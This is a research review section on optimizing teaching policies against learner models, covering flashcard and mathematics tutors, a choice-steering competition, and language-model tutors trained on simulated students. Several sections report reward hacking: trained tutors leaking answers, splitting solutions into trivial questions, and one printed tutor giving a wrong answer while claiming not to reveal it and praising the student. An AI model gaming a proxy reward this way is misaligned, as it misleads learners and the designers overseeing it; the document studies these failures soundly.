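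The links between skills, which researchers either get from an expert or infer from data, are another source of error. Green and colleagues (2011) used an expert's map of these links in a laboratory study with university students. Their optimized policy beat a random order but not a simple rule of thumb or an order written by experts. One plausible reason is that much of the knowledge in the model came from experts, who could apply it without the model.

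Most other studies in the cluster covered basic school mathematics, which the students were presumably also learning in class. A model fitted only to the tutor's records attributes that classroom learning to the tutor, so it would overestimate the effect of whatever exercise came next. This could explain some of the failures, though the studies did not isolate it.

A null result means that the predicted advantage did not appear. Order may still matter in mathematics, since the optimized policy and the baseline may both have been good. In at least three experiments without a significant benefit, including one by the reviewers themselves, researchers had first simulated the policy on a single learner model, which overestimated how well the policy would do. Two of the three came from outside this cluster or tested a different kind of decision, so the problem isn't limited to connected topics.

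Choosing among policies can add to the overestimate. For several experiments on worked examples and tutoring steps, Min Chi and colleagues fitted multiple models, each describing the student differently. They computed the best policy under each model and compared the policies by the reward each one's own model predicted. Selecting by this proxy score favours models that overestimate the reward of their own policies. Mandel and colleagues showed in 2014 that the measure is biased and that more data may not correct it. Some of the policies Chi and colleagues chose this way still helped students, perhaps because each policy chose among only two or three actions, none of them harmful.

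Researchers can also do without a learner model. *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities* describes a system that learned which activities to assign from live students in an online course, without existing course data or a list of the skills each activity taught. It compared favourably with two baseline strategies on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout considered together, but this doesn't establish an advantage in learning gains alone. The approach avoids the errors of a learner model but exposes real students to the system's early mistakes.

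### Teaching a concept with chosen examples

Concept learning lies between flashcards and school mathematics, because its examples depend on one another but all teach a single idea. In the Number Game, which Rafferty and colleagues used in 2016, the student works out a hidden category of numbers. A student told that 3, 7 and 11 belong might guess odd numbers, then switch to prime numbers after learning that 9 does not belong.

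In the simplest of their three learner models, the student holds one guess at a time. When an example contradicts it, the student jumps to another concept that fits the example, with likelier concepts coming up more often. A policy based on this model selects examples that rule out the wrong guesses the student probably holds. Quizzes are also useful, since an answer shows which wrong guess needs correcting. In the more complex models, the student remembers earlier examples or considers several concepts at once, with different degrees of belief in each.

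The optimized policies generally taught people faster than random examples did. But no single policy beat the baselines on every concept task, so a learner model that works for one task can be the wrong choice for a closely related one. The baselines in these studies often included sensible rules of thumb, which makes the successes more convincing than if the policies had only beaten random order. Most of the tasks had little educational value.

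Sen and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a skill chemistry students need, quickly recognizing whether two different kinds of drawing show the same molecule. They used an artificial neural network as the learner model, trained it on a sequence of practice pairs, measured its errors, and searched for a better sequence by making changes that lowered those errors. Such a search can stop at a sequence that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better. The network also has to make mistakes for roughly the same reasons as students, or a sequence that corrects its mistakes won't correct theirs.

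### A competition to steer choices

Experiments in education rarely test many learner models on the same task, so it is hard to tell whether a policy failed because of its model. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that made such a comparison possible. It was designed to test whether designers could steer people better with quantitative models of choice than with qualitative principles from psychology. It measured which of two options people chose, not the knowledge they gained.

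Each participant made 100 choices between two options and learned after each one whether it had earned a reward of one cent. Participants wanted to collect as many rewards as they could, while the designers wanted them to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. Designers had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so they could not favor the target by giving it more rewards. A static schedule fixed the position of every reward in advance, which allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules. A dynamic schedule was a program that placed the next rewards based on the participant's earlier choices.

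Two of the models in question were Q-learning and a rival called CATIE. In Q-learning, a person keeps an estimate of how well each option pays and usually chooses the higher one. In its standard form, the estimate V for the chosen option changes after a reward r (1 for a reward, 0 for none) by

new V = V + α(r − V),

where α sets the speed of learning. The estimate for the other option stays where it was. A designer can exploit this by giving the target early rewards and the other option none. The participant then has a low estimate of the other option and seldom returns to it, so rewards placed there later go unnoticed.

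Before testing people, Dan and Loewenstein tried several schedules on simulated participants who followed the Q-learning model exactly. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target, which would be 50% by chance.

| Basis of the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | not tested |
| Optimized on Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
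| Optimized on CATIE | 53% | 52% |

Optimizing against the right model produced a far stronger effect than the rule of thumb, while optimizing against the wrong one did worse than the rule of thumb and barely better than chance. The difference grew when the schedule adapted to each participant, because adaptation only helps if the model predicts how the participant will react. All of these results come from simulations in which Q-learning was the right model by construction.

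People differed from the simulated participants. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the schedule based on CATIE did best, significantly ahead of schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organizers' report on the results, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task.

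That conclusion can hold only for the static schedules. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered RaCaS, a dynamic program which they had built on the qualitative idea that people are attracted to regular patterns. In the competition, which had 3,521 participants in all, RaCaS beat every other entry, static or dynamic. The 262 people assigned to its two nearly identical versions chose the target 69.8% of the time. It led the best static schedule by between 2 and 8 percentage points (95% confidence intervals for the two versions), which implies that people given that schedule chose the target about 65% of the time.

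These figures show roughly how wrong a model's predictions can be. On simulated Q-learning participants, the CATIE schedule had a bias of 53%. If the schedule that won the static track was of the same kind, Q-learning's prediction for it was about 12 points too low, a negative proxy error. A designer who relied on Q-learning would have rejected the best static schedule. Q-learning's prediction of 64% for its own schedule was too high if that schedule fell well short of the winner, as the significant difference suggests.

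Even among static schedules, the advantage of quantitative models over intuition was small. *Behind RaCaS* describes the team's own static entries, which placed the target's rewards early and hid many of the others. The team put some of the hidden rewards right after a reward on the target, reasoning that people seldom switch just after winning. The best of these schedules reached roughly 64%, which did not differ significantly from the winner's result. Technion UK's statement that the CATIE schedule was significantly better than intuition may refer to the intuitive schedules as a group.

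RaCaS rewarded participants for sticking with the target, in a pattern they could follow. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, before shortening the intervals again. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The program placed rewards on the other option when the participant was about to win on the target, and held back that option's remaining rewards until near the end.

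Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem had found the principle while testing their static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. They built the new program around that feeling. Its success shows that a model fitted to choices and rewards can omit something that strongly affects behaviour, and that a few hours with real participants may reveal it. It doesn't prove that qualitative principles beat models in general, since the program also had the advantage of adapting to each person.

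Steering reduced the participants' rewards. They collected about 25, no more than random choice would have earned. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, collected 28 on average, against 24.6 for the rest. The two options held the same number of rewards, but most people's experience suggested that the target held more, because they had seldom chosen the other option when it held a reward. A schedule that succeeds by this measure can therefore leave people with a false belief about what they are trying to learn. If the organizers had scored programs on how accurately participants judged each option's rewards, the winning program might have ranked near the bottom.

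### What the successful transfers had in common

The policies that worked on people chose among few options at a time. Tutors that selected activity types had two or three, and the competition had two. Flashcard courses have many words, but the words are independent, so the same small model applies to each. A few options can still allow many schedules, as they did in the competition, but every schedule there consisted of the same two options and the same one-cent rewards. An optimizer could rearrange these but could not produce a kind of event that was new to the learner model.

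Researchers had also usually fitted the model to the same task. The competition's organizers gave designers data from 400 people who had already played with other static schedules under the same rules, and vocabulary models were fitted to data from people learning vocabulary. Fitting did not remove the need for a suitable model. Mettler and colleagues' model succeeded without being fitted, and even related concept tasks sometimes favoured different models. But fitting a model to the same task gives researchers a chance to find its larger errors before anyone optimizes against it.

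Many studies also lasted only a single session, and several successful policies planned only one step ahead, so errors in the model had little time to build up. Atkinson's delayed test is a partial exception, and his model had to account explicitly for forgetting to pass it. Over months in a classroom, students forget, learn from other people and change how they work, and any of these can make a prediction from the first week wrong by the last week.

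## What do generators exploit when a language model plays the student?

A tutor built on a language model writes its own sentences instead of choosing among prepared exercises, so it can raise its score in ways its designers didn't list. Designers can train such a tutor by having a second language model play the student. When one group did this without any safeguard, the tutor ended up telling the student the answer in nine out of ten dialogues.

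### How a dialogue becomes a reward

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to tutor mathematics. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. Each problem had a single numerical answer, and the student model could already solve it in 1% to 60% of attempts.

A training dialogue opens with either the student's attempt or a message from the tutor and runs for at most 16 turns. The tutor's instructions forbid it to reveal the answer. Afterwards, the student model receives the whole transcript and writes K = 8 separate solutions to the same problem. The solve rate s is the share of these solutions that end in the correct number.

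A third language model then judges the transcript under two sets of instructions, one about leaked answers and one about the tutor's manner, and returns two verdicts on each. If all four verdicts are favourable, a = 1. A single rejection makes a = 0. The reward is

r = s + λ(a − 1),

where λ is a penalty weight that the designers choose. An accepted dialogue earns its solve rate, and a rejected one earns its solve rate minus λ. Some small extra terms cover format, such as a bonus of 0.1 when the tutor ends the dialogue early.

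The tutor holds eight dialogues on each problem. The training algorithm compares their rewards and makes the tutor's messages in the better-scoring dialogues more likely. One run covered roughly 2,000 problems, or about 16,000 dialogues and 128,000 test solutions. The run took two days and cost about $400.

### Telling the student the answer

Answer leakage occurs when a tutor gives the student the solution, which makes the student's next answer correct without teaching the method. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured it on 500 held-out problems, using a judge from a different model family so that the tutor could not score well just by suiting the judge it had trained with.

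| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Reward from the judges only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Training on the solve rate alone roughly tripled both the proxy score and the leaks. The student's solve rate on the test problems rose from about 22% to 58%, a little below the tutor model's own 66% on such problems. This is about what one would expect if the student mostly copied the tutor's answers, including the wrong ones.

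A leak works because the student model is tested on the problem discussed in the transcript, with the transcript in its input. Language models copy from their input very reliably, so if the correct number appears in the tutor's messages, most of the eight solutions will end in it, even if the student model couldn't solve the problem alone.

The test itself is partly at fault. A pupil who has just heard that the answer is 3 will also write 3, so this tutor would also score high on the same test with a real class. The simulated student adds a second error because it could still read every line of a long solution in the transcript next week, when the pupil will have forgotten most of it.

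The penalty made a large difference. At λ = 1.5 the solve rate still rose by 21.2 points. Even if every leak had turned a certain failure into a certain success, the flagged dialogues could explain only 5.4 of those points, so at least 15.8 came from dialogues in which the judge found no leak. This tutor also beat the untrained one on both measures. (Leaks did not fall steadily as λ rose, which suggests that single runs vary by several percentage points.)

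### What the penalty does not cover

The penalty applies to a leak only when the judges catch it. Suppose that giving the answer produces a solve rate of 0.95, a good hint produces 0.45, and the judges reject 40% of leaks and no hints. At λ = 1, the average reward for a leak is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, which is still higher than the reward for a hint. The hint gets the higher reward only if λ exceeds 1.25, or 0.5 if the judges catch every leak.

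A tutor can also follow the judge's rules while solving most of the problem itself. Under the leakage instructions, the tutor may not give the full answer at the start, set out all the key steps in one message, or walk through the whole solution without involving the student. A tutor that splits the solution into trivial questions still involves the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors trained with a low penalty often asked such questions, for instance what 2 + 3 makes.

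The same instructions let a tutor confirm correct reasoning, and this may open another route. Suppose the student model gets a problem right on a quarter of independent attempts, and the tutor replies only "not quite" or "yes". The chance of at least one right answer in five attempts is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

The transcript then shows which answer was right, and the student model can copy it in the test. This triples the solve rate without the tutor teaching any mathematics. On problems that the student model solves one time in 20, five attempts would raise the solve rate only to 0.23, and the method fails when the tutor cannot recognize the right answer. Still, the student model solves each problem in the training set at least some of the time, so a tutor could gain a good deal by drawing out answers the model can already produce.

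Neither set of judging instructions includes a check that the mathematics is correct, so errors can pass, as in a dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key by mistake and gets 9, and the student has to find what the squaring key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81² = 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, gave 81 as the correct answer, said it was not giving the answer away, and asked the student for the answer. The student repeated 81, and the tutor congratulated it on working this out alone.

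The solve rate would catch this error, since 81 doesn't match the answer key. But a tutor that leaked a correct answer in the same way would still get the full solve rate if the judges accepted the dialogue. One transcript can't show how common this is, but it shows that a tutor's messages can look like guided teaching, with questions, praise and a disclaimer, while the student contributes almost nothing.

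The penalty does not account for what the student could do later or on a different problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the true measure of learning is a delayed test of transfer. They trained against a single student model and tested no people, so the 21.2 points were measured only in simulation.

### How simulated students differ from pupils

The student in these dialogues was a weak language model with instructions to act like a student, let the teacher guide it, and cooperate because the teacher has more experience in mathematics. Nobody fitted it to data from pupils. It makes the mistakes of a small language model, so a tutor trained on it becomes good at correcting those mistakes.

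Yang and colleagues summarize several attempts to compare simulated students with real ones. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes a "competence paradox": a broadly capable model playing a partly ignorant learner writes fluent but unreliable student text, because its habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of the learner. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos et al., 2026) found that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the kinds of mistakes they make. The model can sometimes solve problems beyond the student's level, and sometimes overact and miss problems that the student would solve.

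When a language model knows more than the student it plays, its extra knowledge hides gaps in an explanation. For example, a lesson on simplifying √48 might go straight to 4√3 without mentioning that 48 = 16 × 3. The model can supply the missing step, so the omission doesn't lower the proxy score, but a pupil may get lost there. An optimizer that favors short lessons even slightly would remove such steps first.

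Teachers who tutored simulated students in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova and colleagues, 2025) noticed other differences. They found the students overly attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. When a student is always attentive, a tedious explanation scores as well as an engaging one. A discouraging remark does no harm to a student that is emotionally flat. The second set of judging instructions in the mathematics experiment addresses some of these problems by rejecting overlong messages and tutors who dominate the conversation, but the designers had to think of those rules in advance.

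Replacing the language model that plays the student with a different kind of learner model does not necessarily stop leaks. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor trained partly on a knowledge-tracing model's forecast of whether the student's next answer will be correct. Telling the student the answer makes the next answer correct, so an accurate forecast would reward the tutor for doing so. Scarlatos and colleagues combine the forecast with a rating of teaching quality, which has to serve the same purpose as the penalty λ.

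### Forecasting the pupil instead of playing one

In 2024, He-Yueya and colleagues worked around the problem of the overly knowledgeable student in another way, by asking GPT-3.5 to predict a pupil's test result. Before optimizing any worksheets, they checked whether the predictions agreed with two findings from educational psychology. They invented 120 pupils with random skill levels and had the model predict each one's score after different lessons.

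One of the findings is the expertise reversal effect, in which worked examples lose their advantage over unaided practice as learners become more skilled. An experiment with 42 pupils in Sydney found this pattern in geometry, and GPT-3.5 predicted it for algebra word problems. The other finding is the variability effect. In an experiment with 60 students at a technical school, varied problems helped students who saw worked solutions but not those who had to solve everything themselves. GPT-3.5 predicted this pattern too.

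GPT-3.5's training data may have included descriptions of both effects. He-Yueya and colleagues reply that their prompts did not mention the studies and used new materials from a different topic, which makes simple recall less likely. But the checks used ordinary worksheets made from a standard set of algebra problems, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for worksheets that a search has selected for their high scores.

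The worksheet that scored 87 contains something close to a leak. It includes the named variables and both equations for each of its three problems, so a pupil can finish it without setting up any equations. In the worksheet that scored 34, the pupil has to do this step alone. The help may be right for a complete beginner, as the expertise reversal effect would suggest. But it may also produce pupils who can solve equations only when someone else has written them, and the test consisted of word problems. We can't use the forecast to determine whether the help works, because the forecast's accuracy is itself in question.

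The only outside check on the forecasts was their correlation with the preferences of people with a teaching background. He-Yueya and colleagues recruited 95 such people online and kept 270 ratings from the 56 who passed an attention check, about six for each pair of worksheets. These raters sometimes could not distinguish worksheets that the model scored differently.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. The ten worksheets included the starting one, which teaches the addition of two amounts of sugar and has no equations. Raters would probably have placed it low whatever they thought of the others, and a few plainly poor worksheets can create a correlation even if nobody can rank the good ones, which are the ones optimization chooses among. The raters were also told to consider a different pupil, an eighth-grader who had been taught to set up and solve such equations but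 had not practised, while GPT-3.5's pupil was at the bottom of the scale in both skills.

### A student trained on real records

Yang and colleagues tried to fix the simulated student itself. For their system StudentSim, published in September 2026, they trained one model per subject on the pooled records of many learners. They then adapted copies of these models to 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They scored each copy on fidelity and guidance responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the copy's answers match what the person did on problems held out from training. Guidance responsiveness is how often the copy reaches the correct answer when given a tutor's comment on the person's mistake.

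StudentSim scored higher than GPT-5.4 on fidelity in all three subjects. Its large lead in chess (52% against 23%) overstates the effect of training on individuals, because only StudentSim received a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves from a player's rating. Maia2 alone scored 45%. In mathematics, StudentSim scored 64% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%.

The mathematics figure also exposes a weakness in the measure, which does not penalize a simulator for knowing more than the student when students are usually right. The model has to pick the student's answer from up to four options, and in 70.6% of the test records that answer was correct. A program that always chose the correct option would therefore score 70.6% and beat the trained simulator, even though it would never make a student-like mistake.

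Guidance responsiveness has a more serious problem for anyone who wants to optimize against the simulator, because it measures only how readily the simulated student accepts correction. The 91% in chess is an average over four types of comment, and the results depended on how much each type gave away:

| Type of comment | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the error and states the better move | 99.6% | 96.5% |
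| Compares the move with stronger ones | 95.8% | 77.0% |
| Describes the right plan | 90.8% | 62.2% |
| Asks leading questions | 76.5% | 51.7% |

Real players misread comments, distrust them or follow them to another bad move. If half the players did so after a set of leading questions, a simulator that matched them perfectly would score 50% and rank below both models in the last row.

StudentSim's compliance comes from its training data. Each training record with a comment consists of a problem, a real wrong answer, a tutor's comment and the correct answer, so none shows someone who read the comment and remained wrong. A small share of such records is enough to produce the compliance. A chess simulator reached the correct move in 17% of cases when trained without them, and in 83% when they made up 2.5% of its training data.

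Yang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that psychologists also score learners against a correct answer when testing how they respond to help, and that a simulator that ignored comments could not be used to teach a tutor which comments work. The second argument is right, but a simulator that always complies is no more useful. The training algorithm learns by comparing the rewards for several comments on the same mistake. Suppose a clear comment corrects 80% of real players and a muddled one 40%, while the simulator corrects itself after 99% of both. The reward then contains almost no information about clarity, and any small flaw elsewhere in the scoring can determine which comment scores higher. Yang and colleagues accept that how closely the measure follows a real student's reaction is a separate question, and that answering it would take controlled studies with real students.

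The appendices also report that one mathematics simulator scored 0.565 for responsiveness on a sample of 315 records and 0.952 when rerun on the same records. They attribute the change to tiny numerical differences that flip borderline answers, and they report stable averages on the full set of 879. However, if the flips were independent, the difference between two runs on 315 records would have a standard deviation of at most about 0.04, and the actual gap was nearly ten times that. Many answers must have shifted together. Trying more comments while training a tutor would not average out such an error, because one shift would change the rewards for a whole batch at once.

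### Three rewards for one chess tutor

Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor and compared it with two others. All three tutors began as the same model, already trained on example comments. One had no further training. The other two had reinforcement learning, one with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and the other with the pooled version of StudentSim rather than the copies fitted to individuals.

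Both rewards start from the improvement in the simulated player's move. If D is the change in the chess engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn and capped at ±1,500, the move score is

Q = tanh(D/500).

The tanh function flattens out at 1, so an improvement worth one pawn scores 0.20, five pawns score 0.76, and fifteen score almost 1. For GPT-5.4, Q was the entire reward. The StudentSim reward multiplied Q by two further factors:

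reward = Q × exp(−2(1 − p)) × exp(−3E).

Here p is the estimated probability that the comment is Socratic (teaches by questions), which was the preferred style. E is a weighted average of the estimated probabilities of six kinds of factual error about the board, such as naming a piece that isn't there. Two small classifiers, which the paper calls heads, estimate p and E from the simulator's internal activity as it reads the comment. A comment that improves the move by five pawns keeps its 0.76 if it is Socratic and accurate. If p is 0, it keeps only 0.10.

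(The factors work backwards when the new move is worse than the old one. With Q = −0.76, an accurate comment in the preferred style scores −0.76 and one in the wrong style scores −0.10. A simulated player that nearly always improves would seldom bring this flaw into play.)

Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' comments without knowing which tutor had written them. They produced 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions. Accuracy is the share of comments without a seriously misleading factual error, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

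| Training | Accuracy | Quality of guidance | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% (56 of 74) | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% (53 of 74) | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim with both heads | 90.5% (67 of 74) | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on every rating, both among all raters and among the three strongest. These ratings are better evidence than a score from the simulator because the raters had no part in the training. It is less clear what they show about simulated students.

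The two largest gains, in accuracy and personalization, are in qualities that the heads rewarded. One head penalized factual errors. The other rewarded Socratic comments, and the raters judged personalization for a student who leans towards Socratic teaching. Neither head targeted the overall quality of guidance, where the StudentSim tutor scored only 0.32 points higher than the untrained tutor and 0.23 points higher than the one trained with GPT-5.4.

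Yang and colleagues argue that the simulator still deserves the credit, because the heads use its internal activity and a closed model such as GPT-5.4 gives no access to anything comparable. But the heads' training labels came from a program that checks statements against the board, from GPT-5.4 and from a text classifier, none of which involves observing a student. A designer could add similar checks to the GPT-5.4 reward by applying them to the text of each comment. Training two more tutors, one on StudentSim without the heads and one on GPT-5.4 with such checks, would separate the causes.

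Only the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 got its reward entirely from a simulated student, and its accuracy fell. The drop of three comments out of 74 is weak evidence, but the strongest raters also found fewer accurate comments (17 of 30, against 21 for the untrained tutor). A plausible explanation is that Q was the whole reward, so a comment that recommended a good move for a false reason scored as well as one that gave the true reason. A human player who believed the false reason might find the right move this time but go wrong in the next game.

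Even the improvement from 56 to 67 accurate comments is less certain than it looks, because several raters often judged the same comment. By a rough calculation, the gap is two and a half standard errors if all 74 ratings are treated as independent, and about one and a half if only the 30 positions are.

Above all, the raters were experts who could judge whether a comment was true and well put, but nobody measured whether players played better after reading it. Yang and colleagues leave that to a later study with real students.

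### The exploits sorted by error

The ways of raising a simulated student's score without teaching people depend on different errors, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Error in the simulation | What a generator can do with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The student keeps the whole lesson in view during the test | State the answer, or confirm a lucky guess | Leaks rose from 29.3% to 89.5% in simulated dialogues; confirming guesses is a possibility only |
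| The student knows things that a learner doesn't | Skip steps, or draw out what the model can already do | Role-played pupils answered perfectly after a lesson; no measured exploit |
| The student accepts almost any correction | Name the right answer with a poor or false reason | 99.6% compliance when the comment states the move; a small drop in accuracy with GPT-5.4 as the player |
| The student never loses attention or heart | Write tedious or discouraging lessons | Teachers' observations of simulated students; no measured exploit |
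| The student makes a language model's mistakes | Correct errors that pupils rarely make | Mismatches in types of mistake; no measured exploit |
| The judge or forecaster responds to the look of good teaching | Imitate its form, with questions, hints and praise | One printed dialogue and one worksheet; no measured rate |

Leaks look like the easiest exploit to stop. Designers could easily add a test on a new problem of the same kind, which would make the leaked number useless. The student model's failure to forget is harder to fix. Taking the transcript away before the test wouldn't work, because the model's parameters do not change during a dialogue and everything it has "learned" is in the transcript. Without it, the model's solve rate would return to what it was before the lesson, however good the tutor. To imitate a pupil a week later, designers would have to decide which parts of the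 lesson to leave in, which requires a theory of what pupils remember, as designing flashcard schedulers did.

Correcting a simulated student's excessive compliance requires data that the existing collections mostly lack. The chess and mathematics records contain real mistakes but no reactions to a tutor's comments. The collection of English essays contains real teachers' corrections, but the training target is the corrected text, and there is no record of what the learner wrote next. To learn when explanations fail, a simulator would need records of people who read an explanation and still got the problem wrong.

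## Why can a learner model predict people well and still be unsafe to optimize?

Researchers test a learner model on existing artifacts, such as lessons that teachers or earlier programs wrote, and trust it if its predictions match what people did. Training then moves the generator toward the artifacts that the model scores highest, which may be unlike any that the researchers tested.

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A score has measurement validity if it is accurate for the artifacts that people and programs ordinarily produce. It has optimization validity if artifacts made to score high on it are also good. The paper argues that evidence for the first can't establish the second, because no validation study examines the artifacts that score highest. The error lies outside the range the score was fitted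 to, but in the paper's experiment the score's formula alone was enough to predict where training would end.

### A tutor trained on a teaching rubric

Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index is a rubric for judging how well a lesson plan suits a particular learner. A language model reads an 80-to-120-word description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it chooses one of four options for each of five features: the complexity of the content, the mental task, the amount of support, how the student engages with the material, and the method of the discipline. The model briefly explains each of the resulting 25 choices.

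Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz derived the scoring tables from theories of learning before they scored any plans. The tables give each option a value from −1 to +1 depending on the learner's knowledge and stage on the way to mastery, the setting (guided, collaborative or alone), the level of the goal and the subject. The score for each choice is the mean of two or three of these values, and the index is the mean over all 25 choices. Explanations don't affect the score. The learner's conditions stay fixed, so a novice in the first activity is still a novice in the fifth.

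Plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote for 2,000 invented learners scored +0.29 on average, while random choices would have averaged about +0.18. The 30 lowest-scoring plans were then selected for correction, and the 8 highest-scoring ones were left unmodified as controls.

Outsiders can't retrain Gemini at will, so the researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, in its place. For 589 learners, including the 30, they looked up the best-scoring option for every choice, then trained Qwen to reproduce those options and explanations from a bank of 100 stock phrases. Thirty-one people with degrees in education rated the plans in two rounds several weeks apart. They did not know about the index or that any plans had changed between rounds.

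| Plans | Index before | Index after | Rating before (1 to 5) | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unmodified | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Ratings for the controls rose slightly, but not significantly, so the educators had not simply become harsher. For the corrected plans, the index rose on all five kinds of choice, while the ratings fell on all five and overall.

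The switch from Gemini to Qwen is an unlikely cause. For the same 30 learners, Qwen's plans before training had an index of 0.059, against 0.051 for Gemini's, and repeated options about as often. But no educator rated those Qwen plans, so this conclusion assumes that educators would have rated them as highly as Gemini's.

### Why the best plan was one activity five times

Write c for the learner's conditions and s(a, c) for the score of an activity a. The index for a plan is

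index = [s(a₁, c) + s(a₂, c) + s(a₃, c) + s(a₄, c) + s(a₅, c)] / 5.

No term connects one activity with another, and c is the same in all five places, so the activity that scores highest in first place also scores highest in every other place. The best plan therefore repeats that activity five times. Another plan can tie with it only if a second activity has the same score.

A novice might be working alone to build skills in a formal subject such as mathematics, and have to remember and understand the material. According to the tables, the best activity for this learner combines foundational exposition (1.00), repeated practice (0.75), directive guidance (1.00), manipulating the material (0.67) and a procedural approach (1.00). The activity averages 0.88, so a plan that repeats it five times also scores 0.88. If the tutor instead eases off after three repetitions, replacing the foundational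 exposition with a structured explanation (0.50) and the directive guidance with lighter support (0.25), the last two activities score 0.63 each and the plan drops to 0.78.

The theory behind the index's support values recommends this kind of easing off. In educational psychology, scaffolding is help that a teacher withdraws as the learner becomes able to do without it. The index includes the theory's advice about how much support a given learner needs, but not about when to change it. Better values in the tables wouldn't fix this, because some activity would still score highest.

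After training, Qwen repeated the same five choices in all five activities for every learner, including 200 who were not in the training data. This was almost inevitable because every training example had this form and the model learned the examples almost perfectly. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz worked out the optimum themselves and taught the model to copy it, without any trial and reward. The repetition therefore reflects the formula and doesn't show how readily a generator would find such an optimum alone.

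They also claim that, in practice, only repetition yields a high index. Their evidence is four further models, each trained to correct one of the five kinds of choice while keeping the variety of the original plans. The best of these recovered about a third of the gain, but a model that corrects only one kind of choice shouldn't be expected to recover most of it. Varied plans can score high. In the example above, the plan with fading support scores 0.78, well above the controls' average of 0.59. An optimizer still rejects such plans because they score slightly lower than the repetitive one.

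The argument applies to fewer systems than the paper suggests. The paper lists the reward that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their mathematics tutor among rewards with this form, but that reward depends on a whole dialogue and on the solutions written afterwards. A fitted learner model usually differs from the index too, because its estimate of the learner changes with each exercise. For example, Bayesian knowledge tracing predicts little benefit from further practice once a student has nearly mastered a skill. But it can still fail to detect repetition, because five copies of one exercise produce the same estimate as five different exercises on the same skill answered in the same way.

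### What the educators objected to

The educators noticed the repetition. When asked for a plan's weakest aspect, they named monotony in 19% to 25% of answers about corrected plans, depending on who classified the answers, and in at most 3% of answers about the original plans. Educators who complained of monotony gave corrected plans an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who didn't.

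Even 3.2 is far below the original 4.46, so something else may have lowered the ratings, most obviously the stock phrases. Of the 750 explanations in the corrected plans, 748 repeated a training phrase word for word. The share of the explanations' words that also appeared in the learner's description fell from 21% to 3%. An educator might well mark down a plan that never mentions the learner, whatever choices it contains. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge they cannot separate the two causes, and suggest repeating the study with the corrected choices and explanations in the model's own words.

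A more basic problem is that the index didn't track the educators' judgment even on the original plans. Across those 38 plans, its correlation with their ratings was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero, and they rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans about as highly as the 8 highest-scoring ones. Ninety percent of their ratings for these plans were 4s or 5s, which left little variation for any measure to predict. Still, the experiment can't show that a valid measure became unsafe, because nobody had shown that this one was valid by the educators' standard.

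Part of the mismatch may come from the invented learners. Three of the eleven tables depend on the learner's stage, but the descriptions barely convey it. A simple classifier that guessed the stage from the words in the description scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and Gemini scored 0.16. The educators read the same descriptions, so to some extent the index scored plans using a fact that neither the tutor nor the raters could see.

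The raters were also judging plans for hypothetical people. Their ratings are expert opinion, and how much anyone would have learned from either set of plans is unknown.

### A learner who advances on a timetable

If the problem is that the modeled learner never changes, an obvious fix is to let the learner change. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz kept the tables the same but rescored the plans, assuming that the learner moves up one stage every two activities and counts as informed from the third activity on. The corrected plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 (0.34 against 0.27) but did not reverse. With faster and slower timetables, it ranged from −0.02, which was not significant, to +0.15.

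Only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of conditions still had a best plan with five identical activities. But no one would have spotted a problem with the corrected plans from the new score, because they still scored at least as high as the originals under every timetable, within the margin of error.

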